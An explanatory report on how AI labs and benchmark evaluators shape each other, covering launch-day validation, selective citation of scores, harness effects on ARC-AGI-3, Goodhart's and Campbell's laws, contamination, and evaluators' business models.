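# How AI labs and outside evaluators shape each other: launch-day scores, benchmark citation and training toward published targets

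## Labs, evaluators and the loop between them

AI labs, the companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, compete partly on test scores. When a lab announces a new model, it usually publishes the model's results on a range of tests next to those of its rivals. Some of these scores come from the lab's own staff, and others come from evaluators, outside organisations that test models and publish or sell the results. Labs want evaluators to confirm their results on launch day, while evaluators want to test the newest models early and have people read their rankings. This exchange may change the thing both are trying to measure, because labs have good reason to raise widely watched scores.

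### What a score consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The definition used in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) also includes a claim that the tasks and scoring rule together represent some ability, such as mathematical skill.

Here is an invented question in the multiple-choice style that many benchmarks use. A train covers 180 kilometres in 90 minutes. Is its average speed (A) 60, (B) 90, (C) 120 or (D) 150 kilometres per hour? The evaluator sends the question to the model, looks for a letter in the reply, and gives one point for C and none for any other reply. The score is the percentage of correct answers over several hundred questions. Random guessing would score about 25%.

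Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "two kilometres a minute", but the scoring rule gives it zero because of the format. Micah Hill-Smith, co-founder of the evaluator Artificial Analysis, discussed this kind of problem in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). An evaluator who cares about reasoning can have a second model extract the answer from the reply, while one who cares about following instructions can keep the zero. Such choices are part of the harness, the software around a model during a test, including prompts, tools, memory and step limits. The harness can change a score considerably. By Hill-Smith's account, Google wanted a number that would put its Gemini 1.0 Ultra ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and got one by showing the model 32 worked examples in every topic.

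A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score. A composite score combines results on several benchmarks into one number. The best known is probably Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The version in use in January 2026, since replaced, drew on ten sets of tasks. Hill-Smith called the index the best single number for how smart a model is, but said it doesn't tell the whole story.

A score may be a poor measure even before anyone tries to raise it. Branford and Kraft cite a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks for language models, in which more than half used a contested definition of the ability being tested or didn't define it. Slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what their makers claimed.

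### Who does the testing

Two of the evaluators that labs cite are companies. Artificial Analysis, based in San Francisco, runs its own tests and says it has tested more than 500 models. Vals AI focuses on professional work such as law and finance.

Arena ranks models using a very large number of votes from its visitors. A visitor types a question, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for the better one. Arena began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena.

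Several non-profits do this work too. Epoch AI studies trends in AI and runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by expert mathematicians. ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, which are easy for people but, at least at first, hard for models. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can finish, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, sometimes before release.

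Labs and the firms that sell them data also write benchmarks. OpenAI published GDPval, a collection of office tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs its own version of it. Scale AI, a data vendor, wrote Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Hill-Smith is comfortable with tests from labs as long as the evaluator discloses where they came from. The worry is that a lab knows what is in its own test better than anyone else does.

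### The five links

Labs seek outside validation, while evaluators seek access, income and attention. An evaluator publishes a score, which the lab and others cite, and the score becomes a target for the next model. As a target, it loses some of its meaning, so the evaluator changes it, giving labs a new target. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

Labs are known to seek validation from outside evaluators. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that labs sometimes give his company a private endpoint, which is a connection to a model that the lab controls. If the lab opens this connection before the public can use the model, the evaluator has pre-release access. If the evaluator's result then comes out with the model and the lab uses it in the announcement, the lab has launch-day validation. Labs' reasons for wanting this are easy to infer. Branford and Kraft list recognition,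 downloads, citations and public trust as rewards for winning benchmark contests.

Some evaluators sell services to the companies they rank. OpenAI advertised its o3 model in December 2024 partly on its FrontierMath result. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI had paid for the creation of the benchmark, that OpenAI and Epoch AI had agreed not to disclose this until o3 came out, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. They conclude that such behaviour invalidates the idea of AI evaluation. That conclusion goes further than the facts they report, which show a serious conflict of interest and a poor safeguard but leave open whether OpenAI ever trained on the problems.

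Publication and citation are the easiest parts of the loop to document because they happen in public. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA among the organisations that publicly refer to it. It is harder to establish how much these citations influence anyone. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers about how they choose models. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations. The participants distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. They were students and postdocs recruited through one Canadian university department and its contacts, so the findings can't be generalised to corporate buyers or investors, and their colleagues' recommendations may themselves have been based on leaderboards.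 Still, the interviews are a reason not to assume that a top rank wins users directly.

Labs rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders mostly have to infer from results whether they train toward benchmarks. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that "the things that get measured become things that get targeted by labs". This is informed testimony, but it comes from an evaluator, not a lab. His company's Omniscience index, a test of factual knowledge, subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a model scores better by admitting ignorance than by guessing wrongly. Hill-Smith said one aim was to change the incentives that tests create for labs, which only makes sense if labs respond to scores.

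The last link in the loop is only partly documented. Evaluators do change their tests, but the claim that the old scores had lost their meaning is an inference. Hill-Smith described three versions of the Intelligence Index, each harder than the last, and said that nearly every new model would now saturate the first. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. This can happen through honest progress. The first index included short programming exercises, for example, and models became good at them. Replacing a test is therefore weak evidence that its scores had lost their meaning. Showing that requires comparing the scores with another measure of the same ability and finding that the two diverge.

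### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The expectation that a score will become unreliable once it is targeted comes from economics and social science. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British attempts to control the money supply. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives his original claim as saying that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose a central bank notices that one measure of money has moved in step with spending, and begins to hold that measure down. Banks and their customers shift funds into accounts that the measure leaves out. The measure falls, but spending carries on, and the measure no longer tracks it. Goodhart later called the law "a throwaway line in a speech" that had made him better known than hundreds of more serious articles,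 in an interview for the book *Tickbox* that Radix UK's *Big data* quotes.

Goodhart's law is usually quoted in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, credit the sentence to her 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*. Strathern was following Hoskin (1996), who wrote in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that every measure which becomes a target "becomes a bad measure". One of her examples, the upper second-class degree, has the same problem as a saturated benchmark, because it becomes less useful for telling graduates apart as students and employers come to expect it.

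Manheim and Garrabrant allow for degrees, which Strathern's sentence does not. In their account, people can use a metric to improve a system, and the failure comes when they use it so heavily that further optimisation is useless or harmful. Their account fits benchmarks better, since a lab that trains toward a test may get real gains from it for quite some time.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, arrived at a similar law at about the same time and arguably earlier. He presented a version in Hungary in 1974 and set it out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976). He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second clause adds to Goodhart's law that the activity being measured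 gets worse along with the number. In one of his cases, police departments under pressure to solve more crimes offered burglars lighter sentences for confessing to other burglaries, including some that the burglars had probably not committed. The parallel worry for AI is that labs put their effort into whatever the benchmarks cover.

Campbell called his own evidence "predominantly anecdotal", but the anecdotes are good. In Chicago, elaborate precautions protected the vote count and almost none protected the census, yet local people trusted the census more (Campbell 2011, a reprint). He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs and money, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. If the same holds for AI, a little-known benchmark with weak security may be more informative than a famous one with strong security. Campbell also shared the common hope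 that using several imperfect indicators together would ease the problem, and composite scores rest on much the same hope, but he named someone who doubted it.

### Three ways for a score to rise

Arguments about benchmarks often fail to distinguish cheating, legitimate improvement on a measured skill, and improvement that does not carry over. Campbell describes a school experiment in Texarkana that helps to separate them. Schools hired private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid the contractors according to each child's gain on an achievement test. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test, which most people regarded as a scandal. Campbell wrote that it was "still being debated" whether they could properly have tutored the children on similar items from other tests.

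Training a model on the test itself is like teaching students the answers. A model's training data is contaminated when it contains test tasks or their answers. This can also happen by accident, since labs train on huge quantities of text from the web, where people post test questions. A lab can also make its scores look better by presenting results that no single model achieved. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

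Most of the argument about AI concerns training on items similar to those in the test. Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, though they present this as an assumption rather than a finding. Such tailoring is a form of benchmark-targeted optimisation, which means making choices in training or testing to raise a particular score, whether or not the wider ability improves. It breaks no obvious rule. Hood and Piotrowska draw a comparable line in public spending between "gaming", which exploits loose categories much as tax avoidance does, and fabricating numbers. They illustrate gaming with a cartoon of a Soviet factory that met a target set in tons by making one gigantic nail, which was real output but useless to anyone who needed nails.

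Tailored training may also produce real improvements. In the Latent Space interview, Hill-Smith gave the example of competition mathematics, at which models have become exceptionally good. He thought some of that reasoning was relevant to how people use coding agents, but that the relation was "clearly not one for one". He said explicitly that he did not mean training on test questions.

The score alone can't separate these cases, but further tests can. A model that has memorised the answers will do worse on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, while a model that has learned the skill will do about as well as before. A model whose improvement doesn't carry over to real work will also do about as well on the new questions. Its weakness appears only when it is tested on the work the benchmark was supposed to represent, such as fixing faults in a company's own software. This last test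 is the hardest to run because ordinary work seldom comes with an answer key.

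## How outside scores reach a model's launch announcement

OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models generally available on 9 July 2026. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), included scores from Artificial Analysis for Sol, the largest of the three models. Artificial Analysis published its own findings the same day in *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), where it wrote that it had "supported OpenAI with pre-release evaluation". These two documents show most of the steps between private access and public citation, and ARC Prize's published rules for testing unreleased models show some of the others.

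### From private access to the launch page

The lab first gives the evaluator remote access to the unreleased model. The evaluator then sends its test tasks to the lab's servers, where the lab could store secret tasks and train on them. In its testing policy, ARC Prize requires zero data retention agreements, under which a lab promises to keep no copy of what it receives. It still calls these tasks "Semi-Private" because it accepts that some may leak over time.

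The evaluator then chooses the settings and runs the tests. Artificial Analysis ran Sol at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model works on a problem. For its Coding Agent Index, a composite of three programming tests, it ran each model inside a harness, with Sol in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, so the index compares pairs of model and harness. ARC Prize sets the reasoning levels and length limits in a configuration file and reports a single run rather than an average of several.

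The lab sees the result before the public does. OpenAI's page gave Sol's score of 80 on the Coding Agent Index, 2.8 points ahead of Fable 5, so OpenAI must have had the figure before the page went live. Neither OpenAI nor Artificial Analysis, the evaluator, has published how far in advance OpenAI received it, whether OpenAI saw a draft of the evaluator's post, or whether it could have asked for another run. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis put Sol's cost at about a third of Fable 5's, while OpenAI said "roughly half". OpenAI also claimed a smaller saving than Artificial Analysis did on the coding index, so it evidently did not just copy the evaluator's text.

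ARC Prize tells labs not to expect repeated rounds of testing and feedback, and says its evaluations are not "an iterative development tool". A lab can still learn its score before launch. OpenAI's launch page for its flagship model GPT-6 Astra included a comment on the results by ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, so both organisations had the results beforehand.

The terms on when results can be published are the least public part of the procedure. Artificial Analysis does not give them in its GPT-5.6 post. ARC Prize's policy is to publish results for an unreleased model no later than 30 days after its public release. Sponsors can't impose further embargoes, and ARC Prize promises not to delay or edit results at their request. This is a real safeguard, but it still allows a strong result to appear on launch day and a weak one four weeks later. It also sets no deadline for a model that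 the lab tests and never releases, which matters if labs test several versions and release one.

An evaluator's agreement with a lab can also cover the disclosure of funding, not only the date a score is published. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Epoch AI did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the FrontierMath benchmark until o3 launched. The model had just scored a little over 25% on the benchmark, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. According to Fortune (2025), a contractor for Epoch AI then complained on the web forum LessWrong that the contributing mathematicians had not known about the funding either.

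Finally, the evaluator posts its findings and the lab cites them. Artificial Analysis opened its GPT-5.6 post by reporting that Sol came a close second to Fable 5 at a third of the cost and topped the coding index. Lower down, it reported that Sol trailed Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects, largely because Sol met 42% of the marking criteria against Fable 5's 56%. It also found that Sol's hallucination rate, roughly the share of confident wrong answers, was slightly higher than GPT-5.5's. OpenAI's page included the two favorable results but neither of the unfavorable ones. OpenAI called the coding index "independent" in its chart caption without mentioning the private testing, which readers could learn about from Artificial Analysis.

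The headline of The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* repeated Artificial Analysis's comparison and its estimate of one-third the cost. The headline is a fair summary of the findings, but the lab's page, the evaluator's post and the news story all rest on one set of test runs.

### What a lab cites, and where

A lab chooses which outside results to put in its opening paragraphs, which to put in a table near the bottom, and which to leave out. Two OpenAI launches eight weeks apart illustrate these choices well because the same composite scores favoured the first model and not the second. The table below compares the GPT-5.6 launch page with *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page of 3 September. Two pages from one lab are too few to show how launches generally work.

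| | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis scores in the main text | Intelligence Index, Coding Agent Index | None |
| Artificial Analysis scores in the tables only | GDPval-AA | Intelligence Index, Coding Agent Index |
| Intelligence Index, against the best rival shown | 58.9; Claude Fable 5 had 59.9 | 61.2; Claude Fable 5.1 had 65.7 |
| Coding Agent Index, against the best rival shown | 80; Claude Fable 5 had 77.2 | 67.0; Claude Opus 5 had 68.1 |
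| Some of OpenAI's own tests | Management consulting, medicinal chemistry, research debugging | Design, data science, database migration, hallucination |
| Rival models in the tables | Four Claude models, two Gemini models | Three Claude models, one Gemini model |

In the third paragraph of its July launch announcement, OpenAI called the Intelligence Index "a broad measure of intelligence". In September, when Astra trailed Anthropic's best model by more than four points on the index, OpenAI's announcement included the index only in the last row of a table. The opening paragraph instead named three benchmarks on which Astra scored 98% or more, including FrontierMath's hardest tier.

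OpenAI's announcement shows Astra trailing a rival in five of the 27 rows that include a rival's score: Humanity's Last Exam, both versions of the coding benchmark FrontierCode, and the two Artificial Analysis composites. But a reader who stopped after the first screen would not know that a widely used outside ranking put Astra behind.

The omissions are harder to interpret. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that OpenAI left out Muse Spark 1.3, a Meta model that scored above Astra on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI also left Claude Fable 5.1's Coding Agent Index score blank, though according to The Next Web the model led that index with 70. Fable 5.1 was new, so the result may have come too late, although OpenAI did have the model's Intelligence Index score.

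GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of OpenAI's set of office tasks, was in the July tables but not the September ones. The Next Web reported that Astra had fallen by around 80 points from its predecessor on an "economically-weighted task benchmark" run by Artificial Analysis, a description that fits GDPval-AA. The points are Elo points, which rate models by their wins and losses against each other. SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test on which Sol had scored 64.6% and Fable 5 had scored 80%, was also missing from the September tables. Labs also drop benchmarks for good reasons, such as errors in the tasks, and OpenAI gave no reason for either change. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI cited scores selectively, but two pages aren't enough to show that it did.

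Anthropic used outside scores similarly that summer. In the opening lines of *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, it named GDPval-AA as one of two evaluations on which the model was the new state of the art, and conceded that Opus 5 remained behind another of its own models on cybersecurity. Another lab's announcement in early autumn did not mention GDPval-AA.

A single column of rival scores can come from several sources. On the Astra page, OpenAI took the Claude results on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, from the official leaderboard, where the OSWorld team had reproduced them. It ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. On BenchCAD, a design test, the Claude figures reflect three modifications described in Anthropic's documentation. Two scores in the Fable column belong to Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. No single party ran all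 the tests under the same conditions, although the table looks like one experiment. OpenAI disclosed each of these differences in footnotes.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

A lab's preferred test conditions differed most from an evaluator's on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of ARC Prize's puzzles. The puzzles are small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions, and then win. The score measures how few actions the player needs relative to people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

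When the benchmark came out, ARC Prize allowed no custom harness on its official leaderboard and gave every model the same prompt. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize wanted the test to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into building software around it. Testing with Duke University supported the rule. With a harness built by hand for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

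OpenAI objected on 29 July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), blaming much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score of 7.8% on how the official harness handled memory. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of past moves and some brief notes. If a model worked out on its fifth move that touching a red tile rotates a bar, it would have to work this out again on the sixth unless it had written it down. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters.

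OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the model's history when it grows too long. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens, the units of text a model produces. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester had scored 48%.

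Five weeks later, on the day of Astra's launch, ARC Prize reported results for two conditions. Its Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every lab, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the lab's own memory features, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize does not credit OpenAI's post for the change, but the second condition uses the two settings OpenAI had asked for. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score and a cost for each of six reasoning levels:

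| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

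Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning switched off, compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at full effort. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every effort level. Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. In the Standard harness, for example, "low" effort scored half as much as "none", the opposite of what we would expect if effort helps. ARC Prize does not average over runs, so it's unclear whether this is chance or something odd about the setting.

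ARC Prize and OpenAI stressed different scores. ARC Prize gave both in the first sentence of its summary, with 62.7% first. It called the Standard harness the "apples-to-apples comparison" between labs and believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI gave only 99.9% in its opening paragraph and left 62.7% out of its results table. It mentioned its harness in a footnote to the table, where it wrote that the two settings "better match real-world performance" and did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

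The row is the worst part of the presentation because it compares Astra's 99.9% on one harness with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on another. OpenAI knew how much this mattered, because it had shown in July that Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled with the same two settings. A fair comparison on the Standard harness would be 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, which is still about eight times as high. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% without the caveat.

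The comparison with Opus 5 may be even less informative. The Strands Agents team, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, claims to have scored 99.95% with Opus 5 in its own harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. The result also presumably comes from the public games, which anyone can study beforehand, because ARC Prize doesn't release its Semi-Private ones. But if it is even roughly right, most of the gap between Astra and Opus 5 in OpenAI's table comes from the harnesses.

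ARC Prize also contributed to the confusion. On OpenAI's launch page, Kamradt wrote that Astra had surpassed the human baseline for action efficiency on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That figure comes from the Provider Adapter harness, but the quotation as OpenAI printed it doesn't mention a harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* then presented the quotation as "third-party verification of a genuine jump". The jump was genuine, but the journalist was relying on a quotation that OpenAI had chosen and printed among endorsements from its business customers.

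OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

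OpenAI is right that a test without retained reasoning and compaction understates what customers get, since its products use both. The Duke result doesn't count against these settings, because they weren't built for a particular game. ARC Prize also has a good argument, because each lab's memory features differ and evaluators can't see the retained reasoning. Comparing Provider Adapter scores from two labs therefore compares whole products. Reporting labeled scores with and without these settings is sensible, but it gives every lab a second figure to choose from, and headlines can easily omit the labels.

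### Why the first day matters and why its numbers move

Labs want the score on launch day partly because a model may not stay new for long. In *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), Artificial Analysis counted major releases from four labs between 8 and 16 July 2026, after which the top three models on its index were within three points of each other. In September, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. Artificial Analysis (2026) dated its posts on the two models 22 and 29 September, also seven days apart, which suggests it published both on release day. An evaluator who spent two weeks testing GPT-6 Sol thoroughly would have reported on a model OpenAI had already replaced.

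Evaluators also gain from the timing. According to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis introduced the company in a talk and pointed to its mentions in labs' recent model releases. ARC Prize argues in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that its benchmark became an industry standard because four labs reported scores on it in their model documentation during 2025. If lab citations make a benchmark a standard, evaluators have a reason to be ready when a lab releases a model.

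But launch-day scores are not always stable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the Astra page for Fortune and found that several numbers changed within hours. OpenAI published the page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it for reasons it said it could not disclose, and put it back later that afternoon. The first copy, from 2:23 p.m., listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test. By 5:20 p.m. the rate was 2%, and by the following evening it was back at 4.2%.

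Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath's hardest tier also changed, from 87.8% to 78% and then, by the time of Forlini's article, to 83%, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. Claude's score was 78% when the page had just become widely visible, which made Astra's lead twice what the first copy had shown. OpenAI's table now shows 87.8% again. OpenAI also made a smaller change in Anthropic's favour, raising the scores of two Claude models on HealthBench Professional by 1.5 and 1.9 points.

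On OpenAI's own test of recent software vulnerabilities, Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. OpenAI raised Sol's score to 11.5%, then told Fortune it was considering reversing the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. The table now shows 5.5% again, with a footnote in which OpenAI calls that score an artefact of a 300-turn limit and gives 11.5% as the result at similar settings with fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's if Sol scored 5.5%, and about three and a half times if Sol scored 11.5%.

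An embargoed draft that OpenAI gave journalists listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published page lists 99.9%. Both figures match Astra's Provider Adapter scores in ARC Prize's table, 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at "high". OpenAI notes on the page that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", so it probably switched from the score at the top setting to the best score at any setting, rather than rerunning the test. Journalists already had the earlier number, and Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* printed it.

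Choosing the best of six settings is similar to testing many private versions of a model and publishing the best result, but milder. On this benchmark it raised the score by 1.3 points. It would inflate scores more where results vary more from run to run.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that its changes were corrections toward its best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, since the model version, the time it is allowed, the harness and the grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revised a score.

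Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised the less charitable possibility of "benchmaxxing," the industry's term for rerunning an evaluation under different conditions to get a higher score. They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation for the hallucination test did not even give the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders can't judge the change. If the test had 100 items, chance alone would typically move a true rate of 4.2% by about two points, enough to account for the drop to 2%. With 2,000 items, chance would typically move it by less than half a point, so something else must have changed.

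Forlini's evidence fits hurried work better than a plan to inflate scores. The largest changes did not last, and some of the smaller ones helped Anthropic. Still, the page showed the numbers most favorable to OpenAI when many people first saw it, and few readers go back the next day.

ARC Prize warns that it sometimes can't complete tests at high reasoning levels because the connection to the model times out, and it promises to explain any level it leaves out. Its policy caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more than that, about $358,000 in total at list prices, and ARC Prize does not explain the exception. A model that a lab serves privately before launch may also run with different settings from the public version. An evaluator can check this only by testing again after release, ideally without the lab knowing who is running the test. OpenAI warns that its own scores,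 which it gets in a research environment or through its API, may differ slightly from what ChatGPT users get.

Scores also go out of date when evaluators change their tests. The Next Web reported that Artificial Analysis released a harder version of its Intelligence Index the day after Astra's launch, so the 61.2 on OpenAI's page was already outdated. The Coding Agent Index had changed more between the two OpenAI launches. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80 on version 1.1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 77.2, a lead that OpenAI advertised. By September, on version 1.4, Fable 5 was ahead with 67.2 to Sol's 65.1.

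## How evaluators earn money and who pays them

Testing a new model on its launch day can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, as ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra did. The best-known rankings are free to read, so evaluators need other income, and several sell services to the labs they rank.

### Free rankings and paid services

Artificial Analysis started in 2023 as a side project. Its founders, Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, told Latent Space that they spent hundreds of dollars of their own money on the first tests. By January 2026 the company had just over 20 staff and two main groups of customers. Businesses that use AI subscribe to its reports, for example on whether to buy access to a model or run one on leased chips. Companies that build AI pay it to test their products privately and tell them the results.

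Hill-Smith said that "no one pays to be on the website", and Cameron said that "you can't pay us for better results". Both statements could be true even if labs supplied most of the company's income.

The company has also sold help with launches. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025), a report on the third quarter of that year, advertised a service called "AI Launch Support", offering "trusted performance metrics, brand assets, and independent validation". Subscriptions started at $3,000 a quarter. This doesn't contradict Hill-Smith, since a lab could buy the service without changing its place in the ranking. But Artificial Analysis can earn money from launch-day validation itself, and a lab with a poor result would have little reason to buy brand assets. In July 2026 the company wrote that it had "supported OpenAI with pre-release evaluation" of GPT-5.6, but it did not say whether OpenAI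 had paid.

Artificial Analysis is also connected to the labs through its investors. According to Latent Space, it raised its seed round from Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both took AI jobs at Meta in 2025. The company's later publications don't appear to favour Meta. In the same third-quarter report, it noted that Meta had not released a new model since April and that the Llama models had lost ground in its survey of AI users.

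Companies can also support an evaluator by contributing tests. On 25 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a Cyber Index, a composite score for how well AI agents find and fix software vulnerabilities. The index draws on three benchmarks that Artificial Analysis describes as open and contributed by partners. The launch partners include IBM and NVIDIA, which both build models, so the index may rank companies that helped create it. Artificial Analysis did name the partners, which is Hill-Smith's condition for using tests that labs have written.

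Vals AI sells testing to companies that build or buy AI products. Its first report on legal software, published in February 2025, compared several products with human lawyers on seven tasks. The software makers chose which tasks to enter, and LexisNexis withdrew its product after Vals AI had tested it, so readers never saw its results. An evaluator that needs a company's cooperation may have to accept such terms, even though the companies that did badly are the most likely to drop out.

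### Arena's revenue

Arena, then called LMArena, had nothing to sell when it became a company in April 2025. It wrote that it had not "fully worked out the business model" but knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluation. In September, it launched a paid service with the post *AI Evaluations*, offering labs and other businesses detailed assessments based on feedback from its visitors, samples of that feedback so that customers could check the results, and guaranteed delivery dates.

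LMArena's customers include some of the most prominent companies in its ranking. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI as customers when it announced its January funding round, and The Information reported that Microsoft was one too. The Information also reported that some of the new money would pay for the computing power to run the models that LMArena evaluates for these customers.

In the January announcement, LMArena said that its "annualized consumption run rate" had passed $30 million in December. A run rate scales the revenue of a short recent period, often a month, up to a year, so this figure means about $2.5 million a month. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, then announced a run rate above $100 million, or about $8.3 million a month, in *$100M in eight months*, a post thanking users. Neither figure is what Arena had earned in a year. Customers also pay for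 what they use, so they could stop at short notice, as Angelopoulos acknowledged to TechCrunch, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

The press reports agree with these figures but don't independently confirm them, because they all trace back to Arena. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) attributed the $30 million to the company. Sacra, a research site for investors, presents the $30 million and the $100 million as its own estimates, though they exactly match the numbers Arena had announced. Nobody outside the company appears to have published figures from its accounts. The growth is still plausible, because investors who would normally see the accounts put in another $200 million in October 2026 at a $3.1 billion valuation. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*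 (2026) reported that Arena still described its revenue as more than $100 million, as it had in June.

Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led that round. No lab appears in the lists of Arena's investors, but both firms hold shares in companies that Arena ranks. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed has put large sums into Anthropic.

Design Arena, a younger company, asks visitors to vote on websites and other designs made by models. Sacra's *Design Arena* describes a business much like Arena's, in which the public site is free and labs pay for private evaluations, user preference data and launch-day benchmarking. Sacra puts Design Arena's annualized revenue at $60 million in July 2026. The company's chief executive has given the same number, so it is best read as the company's own claim.

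Sacra reports that a few large customers supply most of Design Arena's revenue, and it infers from Arena's rapid growth that Arena's early income was similarly concentrated. An evaluator paid equally by five labs would lose a fifth of its revenue if one left, so it has far more to lose by offending a customer than a newspaper with thousands of advertisers does.

### Selling the test and the training data

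Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as the data vendors Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, The Next Web reported. These vendors recruit people, often professionals such as lawyers and doctors, to write and grade the examples on which labs train their models. The comparison makes sense because Arena's customers also use what they buy to improve their models, which LMArena listed in *AI Evaluations* as one of the service's purposes.

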